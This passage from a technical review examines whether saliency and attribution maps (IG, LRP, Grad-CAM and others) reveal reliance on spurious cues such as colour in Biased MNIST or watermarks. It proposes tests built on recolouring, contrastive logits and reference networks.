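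Clark and colleagues had set out five hypotheses about what drives attribution.

| Hypothesis | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Information about the class | High importance after confounded training, whether or not the test image has a watermark |
| Suppression | Higher importance after balanced training than after training without watermarks |
| Novelty | High importance only for watermarked images after training without watermarks |
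| Image salience | High importance for watermarked images after every kind of training |
| None of these, or a mixture | No single pattern |

The results fit image salience best. The next table gives the percentage of the variance in relative importance that each factor explained. Gradient SHAP is closely related to IG, and Deconvolution is a modified gradient that passes only positive signals back through each ReLU unit. The two versions of LRP use different rules for dividing the score.

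| Method | Watermark in the test image, all settings | Training setting, all three | Training setting, confounded against balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 31 | 2 |
| IG | 64 | 11 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 10 | 2 |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 8 | 3 |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 15 | 3 |

The percentage of variance a factor explains depends on the square of its effect, so comparing percentages exaggerates the difference between effects. In a comparison of only confounded and balanced training, the watermark's presence explains 70% of the variance for IG and the training setting explains 2%. That is a ratio of 35 to 1, but the watermark's effect is only about 6 times as large. In the table of means, adding the watermark raised IG's relative importance by about 0.7, while confounded training raised it by about 0.12 on average.

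The training effect was small but went in the expected direction for all five methods. It would be of little use to a person with only one map. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the published means and standard errors imply that the best cut-off would identify the training setting from a watermarked cat about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The published scores are averages over five networks, so the task would probably be harder with a single network.

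The maps gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. This contradicts the idea that attribution mainly follows information about the class, but the maps may still have been accurate. Those networks had never learned to ignore a watermark, and their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced images and 0.85 on confounded ones. The watermark was probably affecting their predictions, so an accurate map should highlight it. The balanced networks are therefore better evidence that maps follow image salience.

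### Reversing the colour scale

A pale watermark is brighter than its surroundings and has sharp edges. To separate these properties, Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the same pictures stored with 0 as the brightest value and 1 as the darkest. The networks still relied on the watermark, with AUROC falling from 0.92 to 0.78, and the edge detector's response did not change.

The attribution maps did change. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermarked area now got less relative importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. IG also reversed for the confounded and balanced networks, but showed no visible shift for networks trained without watermarks. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance. Clark and colleagues conclude that raw pixel values mattered more than edges for most methods.

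The formula for IG explains much of this. The software's default baseline is an array of zeros, which is black on the ordinary scale and white on the reversed one. A pale watermark differs greatly from black but only slightly from white, so the reversal gives it a smaller multiplier. LRP-ε has a similar multiplier because it equals the gradient times the input in ReLU networks without constant terms. One could therefore blame the default baseline rather than IG itself, but the watermark's prominence in the map still depended on a storage convention that barely affected the networks' performance.

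### A cue spread over the whole picture

The second experiment by Clark and colleagues is closer to Biased MNIST because its cue, lightness, has no location. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the confounded setting, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In the baseline setting, all pictures had the same intermediate distribution of lightness.

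Confounded networks scored an AUROC of 0.97 on confounded images but only 0.64 on balanced ones, a much larger drop than in the watermark study. Networks trained in the other two settings stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 on every test set.

The measure here was attribution on the lightness channel relative to the average of the three channels. For IG, Gradient SHAP and both versions of LRP, brighter pictures had higher values than darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. If these methods measured how informative the lightness was, dark and light pictures should have had similar values in the confounded setting, because darkness indicated an animal just as strongly as brightness indicated a vehicle.

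Multiplying gradients by input values would by itself produce this pattern, even if the network had learned nothing about lightness. Suppose the network's average gradients are equally large in all three channels, and the average hue and saturation are both 0.5. The average lightness was about 0.33 in darkened pictures, 0.5 in normal ones and 0.67 in lightened ones. The lightness channel's relative importance would then be 0.75, 1.0 and 1.2 respectively.

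Deconvolution, which has no such multiplier, gave the lightness channel slightly more importance for both darkened and lightened pictures than for normal ones in the confounded setting, and showed no noticeable difference in the other two settings. An informative map should show this pattern. The result also counts against the broadest version of the salience explanation, because the same networks and pictures gave a different result with another method.

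### How far the conclusion extends

Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level properties of the test image dominate attribution, largely independently of the model. Their experiments support this for the maps they measured, but they took absolute values and divided by the average over the picture, which removed the sign and overall size of the IG scores. As in the suppressor example, absolute values hide positive and negative scores that cancel. A signed total might therefore have separated confounded from balanced networks much better. Their criticism still applies to the usual heat map, which discards the same information.

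The cues were also much weaker than colour is in Biased MNIST. A rule based only on the watermark would have an AUROC of 0.80 on confounded data, while networks trained without watermarks reached 0.90 by recognising the animals. The animals were therefore useful for classification even in the confounded data. In Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.999, shape adds almost nothing to what colour already predicts, and the ordinary network classified almost entirely by colour. The maps of such a network might differ more from those of a clean network than the confounded and balanced maps differed from each other.

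Schaaf and colleagues' experiment with cats and balls suggests that strong cues do have a larger effect. The ball got a much larger share of the attribution in biased networks than in clean ones. It was equally visible in both cases, so image salience can't explain the difference. But the ball occupied its own part of the picture, unlike the background colour of a digit.

Clark et al. (2026) used one general type of network with default settings and did not test plain gradient saliency. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024) compared attribution methods on three architectures and found that popular methods often did not significantly outperform edge detectors or random baselines. However, the maps could differ greatly between architectures, which would not happen if they depended only on the image. The 2026 paper accepts that class information and novelty may both contribute to attribution. Its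 evidence shows that one unsigned map highlighting a prominent structure is not enough to infer that the classifier relies on that structure, but it does not show that maps contain no information about training.

### A white digit on a coloured background

The effect of image salience on maps for Biased MNIST can be predicted using an untrained linear classifier whose weights are random and equally variable in every channel. With a baseline of zeros, each IG score is a random weight times the stored input value. If the software adds the absolute scores of the three channels, a pixel's average brightness in the map is proportional to the sum of its absolute stored values.

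| Picture and colour scale | Stored stroke values | Stored background values | Average brightness in the map, digit to background |
|---|---|---|---|
| White on red, 0 is darkest | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 3 to 1 |
| White on red, 0 is mid-grey | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 1 to 1 |
| White on red, 0 is brightest | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 0 to 2 |
| Black on red, 0 is darkest | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 to 1 |

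The digit can be the brightest part of the map, blend into the background or be completely black, although the classifier has learned nothing in any of the four cases. How much the digit stands out also depends on the background colour. On pure yellow, which has the maximum value in both red and green, the ratio in the first row would be 3 to 2, so the digit would stand out less than on red. Someone comparing the two maps might wrongly conclude that the classifier used shape more on red pictures.

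Gradient saliency does not multiply the gradient by the input, so its map of this linear classifier would be random noise. In networks with ReLU units, the map can still show the digit, as it did with the random 3 by 3 filter. The silhouette produced by one-pixel filters does not depend on training either.

A digit-shaped map is weak evidence that a network uses shape, because networks that use colour are likely to produce one too. Suppose that 95% of shape-using networks and 90% of colour-using networks produce such a map. If both kinds of network were equally likely beforehand, seeing the map would raise the probability that the network uses shape from 50% to only about 51%.

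## Comparisons that tell reliance on colour from reliance on shape

Two classifiers can use different cues and still produce almost the same map. In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this with computer-drawn pictures of red and blue cubes and balls. They attached two linear classifiers to the same fixed network and trained one to tell cubes from balls and the other to tell red from blue. The four combinations of colour and shape were equally common, so neither cue helped predict the other. In a demonstration with two pictures, the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical because both highlighted the object.

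Two pictures are a small sample, but they illustrate why a single map is weak evidence of whether a classifier uses colour or shape. A useful test has to give different results for the two kinds of classifier. Suppose repainting the background usually changes the answers of 95% of colour-using networks and 5% of shape-using ones. If both kinds were equally likely beforehand, seeing the answers change would raise the probability that a network uses colour from 50% to 95%. The digit-shaped map in the previous section changed the probability by about one percentage point.

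The following proposed procedure for Biased MNIST combines tests of this kind. Most of its parts come from published work.

1. Repaint the backgrounds of test images, swap the digits separately, and record how the outputs change.
2. Train reference networks that use only colour or only shape, each from several random starting points, and keep some untrained networks.
3. On bias-conflicting images, explain the logit of the true digit minus the logit of the digit assigned to the background colour.
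4. Compute IG for that difference from a recoloured baseline and from a digit-swapped baseline, and compare the totals.
5. Compare the background's share of the attribution with its range among the reference networks.

### Making the cues disagree

Colour and shape both indicate 3 when a 3 is on a blue background, but they conflict when the background is red, the colour assigned to 7. The shape of the 3 should then raise the difference M = z₃ − z₇, and the red background should lower it.

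Researchers call this kind of explanation contrastive. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases the question as "Why P, rather than Q?" and answers it with Grad-CAM maps. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) points out that if the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity h, then z₃ − z₇ = (w₃ − w₇)·h, so only activity along the direction w₃ − w₇ affects the difference. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies IG to a difference between logits and keeps the signs, but it scores concepts inside the network instead of pixels.

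Another option is to compute the map from the probability of the chosen class, which compares that class with a weighted average of all the classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examined a method of this kind and judged it more an explanation than a new method, because others had already used the same calculation. In Biased MNIST the experimenter knows which rival digit the colour suggests, so it is simpler to compare the logits of the two digits. This also avoids a problem with probabilities, whose gradients shrink when a network is confident. Shrinking gradients may be why *Null importance* (2026) found saliency maps close to zero for correctly classified MNIST digits.

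In the earlier classifier that adds up evidence, a clearly written digit adds 8 to its own logit, and the background adds 5 to the logit of the digit assigned to its colour. The table gives this classifier's M for four pictures, as an example of what to expect.

| | Blue background (assigned to 3) | Red background (assigned to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Handwritten 7 | −3 | −13 |

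Repainting the 3 from blue to red lowers M by 10. Replacing the 3 with a 7 on red lowers it by 16. The fourth picture is a 7 on blue. Repainting it red also lowers M by 10, so the effects of the two cues add up here. A trained network might use colour mainly when the handwriting is unclear, and the effect of repainting would then vary from digit to digit.

Swapping a 3 for a 7 also changes the handwriting, stroke thickness and area covered, so the comparison needs a control. Replacing the 3 with other 3s provides one. If M varies as much among 3s as between 3s and 7s, the swap is not evidence that the network recognises digits. Choosing digits of similar area and averaging over many of them would reduce the effect of these other differences.

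### Reference networks

The reference networks should have the same architecture as the network under test. The experimenter trains the shape reference on randomly coloured digits (ρ = 0.1) and the colour reference on the same images relabelled by colour. For example, a 3 on red gets the label 7 because red is the colour assigned to 7. Shape then carries no information about the label. Bahng and colleagues trained a network with one-pixel filters that also uses only colour, but its maps might look different because of its filters.

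A network trained on labels that reward the use of a cue may still not use it, so each reference network also has to go through the recolouring and digit-swapping tests. The untrained networks don't need these tests, because their maps are there to show how much of the pattern comes from the picture and the architecture alone.

Several starting points are necessary because training runs can differ greatly. The three runs by Bahng and colleagues at ρ = 0.997 had a standard error of 12.1 percentage points in unbiased accuracy, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 points between runs. If the network under test differed only by chance from n reference networks, it would have the highest background share with probability 1/(n + 1), which is one in six with five references and one in twenty with nineteen. Barsbey and colleagues used ten seeds for their IG measurements, which would give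 one in eleven.

Testing more images makes the estimate for one network more precise, but measuring how much the result varies between training runs requires training more networks.

### Two baselines and their totals

For a 3 on red, the recoloured baseline is the same 3 on blue, and the digit-swapped baseline is a 7 on red. Both are bias-aligned, so they resemble the pictures that dominated training. By completeness, the IG scores for M add up to

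colour total = M(3 on red) − M(3 on blue) = 3 − 13 = −10,

shape total = M(3 on red) − M(7 on red) = 3 − (−13) = 16.

The two totals add up to 6. Their sum is twice the value of M for the 3 on red whenever M has equal and opposite values on the two baselines, as it does here. In that case, the classifier scores 3 above 7 exactly when the shape total is larger in magnitude than the colour total. A black baseline would give one total, M(3 on red) − M(black), that combines the effects of both cues.

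*GANMEX* gives some support for matched baselines. It explains a classifier that distinguishes apples from oranges, which have similar shapes but different colours. With black, white and blurred baselines, the maps commonly highlighted either the background or the edges of the fruit, and highlighted edges could falsely suggest that the classifier used shape. When the baseline was a matching picture of the other fruit, produced by a generative network, the maps highlighted the whole fruit.

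This comparison assumes that the classifier used colour, which is plausible but untested. Painting the apples orange and running the classifier again would have provided independent evidence of whether it did. Mucsányi and colleagues criticise similar reasoning in the original evidence for IG. People found its maps sensible because they highlighted the objects a person would look at, and the textbook calls this a severe case of confirmation bias.

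Experimenters can also test the map from a digit-swapped baseline by editing the pixels it highlights. *IG2* (2024) explains why a network classifies an ordinary MNIST image as a 5, using a 3, a 6 and a 9 as references. The paper's method highlighted different parts of the 5 than expected gradients did. Removing the upper right pixels, which expected gradients had highlighted, did not change the prediction. Those pixels may still have affected the logits, so recording the change in M would be a more sensitive check.

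### The background's share

The background's share of the attribution changes with the baseline and other settings, so it is useful only for comparing networks on the same pictures with the same settings.

Suppose the background's share is 50–60% in the shape references and 70–80% in the colour references. A share of 75% would then be reasonable evidence that the network uses colour. If the ranges were instead 50–75% and 55–80%, a share of 65% would be uninformative. A share halfway between the two groups would not show that the network relies half on colour, because the share does not necessarily rise evenly with reliance.

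The ranges may well overlap. Clark and colleagues found that the visibility of a watermark affected their maps much more than the training data did. If recolouring clearly separates the two groups of reference networks but the background share does not, the share is a poor measure of reliance.

### Predicted results

The next table contains predictions, not experimental results. Values are for a white 3 on red unless otherwise noted. The numbers for M and the IG totals come from the additive example, with shape evidence set to zero for the colour-only classifier and colour evidence set to zero for the shape-only classifier.

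| Measurement | Colour-only (predicted) | Shape-only (predicted) | Mixed (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 7 | 3 | 3 if written clearly, perhaps 7 if not |
| Accuracy on all bias-conflicting images | About 0% | About 99% | Anywhere between |
| M = z₃ − z₇ | −5 | 8 | 3 |
| IG total, recoloured baseline | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| IG total, digit-swapped baseline | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Location of scores, recoloured baseline | Background | Background, with a total near zero | Background |
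| Brightest area, black baseline | Digit or background | Digit or background | Digit or background |
| Background share, black baseline | Within the colour references | Within the shape references | Hard to predict |

The two IG totals distinguish all three classifiers, but the location of the bright area does not distinguish any of them. In a real colour-only network, the digit-swapped total would be only roughly zero, because the two digits differ in area.

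The sign of the colour total also matters. The network that Bahng and colleagues trained with LearnedMixin learned to avoid the digit assigned to the background colour. If a background subtracts 2 from the logit of its assigned digit, M is 10 for the 3 on red and 6 for the 3 on blue, so the colour total is +4. With absolute values, this network would look like one that follows colour weakly, although its errors would be the opposite.

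### Published maps of coloured digits

A limited literature search found no published measurements of gradient saliency or IG maps on Biased MNIST or Colored MNIST that could test these predictions. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows Grad-CAM maps for Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.999 and describes them in words. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2021) uses Grad-CAM only for faces. For Colored MNIST, it plots the network's internal activity and reports that this activity follows colour in an ordinary network but follows the digit in its debiased network.

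*Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) shows class activation maps, which are closely related to Grad-CAM, for bias-conflicting images in Colored MNIST. It reports that ordinary networks focus on non-essential parts of the image, while its debiased network focuses on the digits. But the colour in this dataset is on the digit, so a map that shifts towards the digit does not show that the network has switched from colour to shape. The maps do suggest that debiasing changed the network, though its accuracy on images with other colours would show this more directly.

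### Neckties and smiles

The fullest measurements of how debiasing changes attribution come from photographs. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA to recognise smiles. The sensitive attribute was whether the person wore a necktie or, in a second task, a hat. They varied the correlation between attribute and smile from 0 to 0.8 by selecting training images, and balanced the test images.

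They then debiased the network in several ways and compared its IG and LRP maps before and after. Four metrics summarise the scores inside a rectangle drawn roughly around the necktie.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Rectangle Relevance Fraction (RRF) | Sum of the scores in the rectangle divided by the sum over the whole picture |
| Average Difference in Region (ADR) | Average score in the rectangle before debiasing minus the average after |
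| Decreased Intensity Fraction (DIF) | Share of the rectangle's pixels whose score fell |
| Rectangle Difference Distribution Testing (RDDT) | 1 if the average score in the rectangle fell significantly across images (p < 0.01), otherwise 0 |

The ordinary network's maps showed considerable attribution in the necktie area, and most of the debiasing methods reduced it. Continuing the training with a fairness objective changed the LRP maps modestly. Methods from the ClArC family, which act on a chosen concept in the network's internal activity, changed them more. RR-ClArC, the strongest of these, almost eliminated the necktie attribution except in pictures of unsmiling people wearing neckties. Sztukiewicz and colleagues note that the ordinary network's necktie attribution had also stood out most in this group.

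Most methods also improved fairness on the balanced test images, measured by equalised odds, which here is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate between people with and without neckties. Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that improving fairness and moving attribution away from the sensitive attribute go together. The results support this for attributes with a definite location. They do not show that a lower necktie score is enough for fairness, because a network could infer a necktie from a suit jacket outside the rectangle.

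One method, threshold adjustment, left the maps unchanged. It changes only how high the score for "smiling" must be before the network gives that answer, not how the network calculates the score. This result is therefore not evidence that the maps are accurate, but it does show that decisions can change when the maps do not. On Biased MNIST, for example, subtracting a constant from z₇ could turn some wrong 7s into correct 3s without altering either IG total.

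Three of the metrics also depend on the overall size of the scores. If a second network's logits were all half as large as the first's, the two networks would give the same answers, but the second's IG scores would be half as large. Unless the software rescaled the maps, any rectangle with positive scores would have a positive ADR and a DIF of 100%, and RDDT would probably be 1. Only RRF would show that the balance between the necktie and the rest of the picture had not changed.

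Measuring attribution inside a rectangle does not show which property of its contents the network uses. The same score for a necktie could come from the tie's colour, its outline or the collar beside it. The problem is worse in Biased MNIST, where the background contributes to both the colour cue and the shape cue.

*Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution* (De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) proposes a way to find the relevant region without drawing it by hand. The method trains a separate network to predict a sensitive attribute of a whole photograph from one small patch, and treats confident predictions as a sign that the patch carries information about the attribute. For hair colour and glasses, the regions match what people would expect. For Biased MNIST, nearly every patch wider than a stroke would reveal the colour, so the region would be almost the whole picture.

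Changing the colour of a region is more informative than adding up its scores. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) covers parts of a picture with different colours and makes a separate map for each colour. If a red cover and a blue cover in the same place affect the output differently, the network must respond to colour there. Many maps of ImageNet photographs depended little on the covering colour. A cover also adds edges and may hide part of the object, so repainting the whole background is a cleaner test for Biased MNIST.

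### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

All these comparisons require someone to suspect colour first. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for spurious cues in a trained network without being told what the cues are. Their method needs images with correct class labels, but no labels for colour, background or gender.

The first step divides the network's internal activity into concepts. For each class, the method collects the images that the network assigns to it, cuts them into patches and records the last hidden layer's activity for each patch. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table of activity A as UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept, a pattern of activity that recurs across patches, and U records how strongly each patch contains each concept. U and W have no negative entries, so concepts can only add to the activity.

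Next, they take images that the network gets wrong and ask which concepts would have to change to correct the answer. If a is the activity for an image and L is the loss for its correct label, they compute

a′ = a − d∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the activity and d is the size of the step. They set any negative values to zero and work out which concepts are present in a and in a′. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

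If red is the colour assigned to 1 and the network misses a 1 on another colour, the correction should mainly add red, because the image already has the right shape. If the network classifies a red 4 as a 1, the correction should mainly remove red, because the image doesn't have the shape of a 1. A concept's bias score is the average of the net share of missed images to which the correction adds the concept and the net share of false alarms from which it removes the concept.

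Suppose red is present in 10% of the missed 1s before the step and 95% after it, and in 90% of the false 1s before and 30% after. The differences are 0.85 and 0.60, and the bias score is their mean, 0.725. Vitry and colleagues treat scores above 0.55 as a sign of a spurious cue.

The step is large, since they set d to 20,000 after finding that larger steps made the score more reliable. If the last layer is linear and the network is confident in a wrong answer k when the correct answer is y, the step moves the activity along w_y − w_k, the same direction that a contrastive explanation uses. With d this large, the activity after the step probably depends more on how the last layer distinguishes the two classes than on the particular image.

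Vitry and colleagues tested the method on a coloured version of MNIST, adapted from the code of Bahng and colleagues, with a 95% correlation between colour and digit. The colour was probably on the stroke, since they mention a "grey number". The biased networks had concepts closely aligned with colour, and high bias scores generally identified them. An automatic labelling tool usually named the right colour for each digit's suspected concept. But the method found no bias concept in any of the ten runs for 9, whose assigned colour was grey. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network treated grey as a default. The dogs in Schaaf and colleagues' study may have posed a similar problem, since the missing ball left nothing to highlight.

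The method also raised false alarms. In networks trained on digits with independent colours, it still flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts, depending on the images used for the audit. Vitry and colleagues say that the method does not hallucinate bias where the network learned none. This is fair if they mean colour bias specifically, since the flagged concepts had almost no correlation with colour. But someone who didn't know whether the network was biased would still have had a few suspicious concepts to investigate. Badly written digits could produce such concepts, since correcting a poor 1 may require adding the shape of a 1.

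To test whether the suspected concepts mattered, Vitry and colleagues removed them from the network's internal activity and ran the remaining layers. They did this for Waterbirds, where water birds usually appear on water and land birds on land, and for blond hair in CelebA, where the known shortcut is gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of class and shortcut) in per cent, with standard errors.

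| Dataset | Ordinary network | Suspected concepts removed | Same number of random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
| CelebA | 43.4 ± 2.5 | 53.8 ± 4.1 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the method found something the network relied on. The suspected concepts were mostly background, and the labelling tool described them with words such as "bamboo" and "wave". The CelebA result is less certain because the effects of removing random concepts varied so much. The suspected concepts in CelebA were only weakly correlated with gender, and many showed hair. Vitry and colleagues think these concepts captured the length and shape of hair more than its colour, which would make them partial stand-ins for gender.

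Removing the colour concepts from the coloured digits gave mixed results and sometimes lowered worst-group accuracy. Removing concepts at random did more damage, so the method had not chosen the concepts arbitrarily. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the concepts combined colour with shape, so removing one also removed some of the other. Moving from pixels to concepts may therefore reduce the problem of overlapping cues without eliminating it.

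The method also needs misclassified images. On a biased test set of 10,000 images at ρ = 0.999, a network that follows colour makes only about 10 errors, or one per digit. On the unbiased set, the network that Bahng and colleagues trained would make about 8,960 errors. Someone looking for an unknown cue therefore needs images in which that cue doesn't match the correct label, and may have to collect varied images without knowing what should vary.

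### Whether recolouring makes the map redundant

If the images can be recoloured, a map isn't needed to find out only whether a particular network relies on colour. The difference between the network's outputs for the original and recoloured images equals the IG total from a recoloured baseline, and computing it takes just two runs of the network.

Running the network twice also takes less computation. *IG2* reports that, for ImageNet photographs, a single gradient took 0.13 seconds per image and IG took 8.14 seconds. Even trying all nine alternative colours would need only ten runs and no gradients.

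The experimenter can also use the map to guess where the network reads the colour. The earlier picture has 634 background pixels, so there are 2⁶³⁴ ways to choose which of them to repaint, too many to try. If IG from a recoloured baseline puts nearly all the score on one corner, the experimenter can repaint that corner alone and then everything except that corner. The location matters in practice because cropping the picture might disable a network that reads the corner but would hardly affect one that averages the background. The repainting is still necessary because IG can highlight pixels whose effects always cancel in real images, as in the example with two bright corner dots.

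Maps can also suggest a cue that nobody has thought to recolour. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a network trained to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from a search engine. Its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it had learned a gender stereotype. The researchers balanced the training pictures and trained a second network. It did better on a balanced test set, and its maps highlighted white coats and stethoscopes. The maps are only a few examples, and a highlighted face does not prove that a network uses gender. But they led to a specific change in the data, and the change in accuracy was evidence independent of the maps.

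Sensitive attributes such as gender often cannot be changed as cleanly as a background can be repainted, so people may have little besides maps and accuracy figures for different groups. Experimenters can then use Biased MNIST to test the mapping method, because recolouring shows which reference networks use colour. If the method cannot tell those networks apart, its maps deserve little weight in a harder case. Even if it can, the experimenter still has to show that it works when the cue is less uniform than a flat background and the network relies on it only in part.
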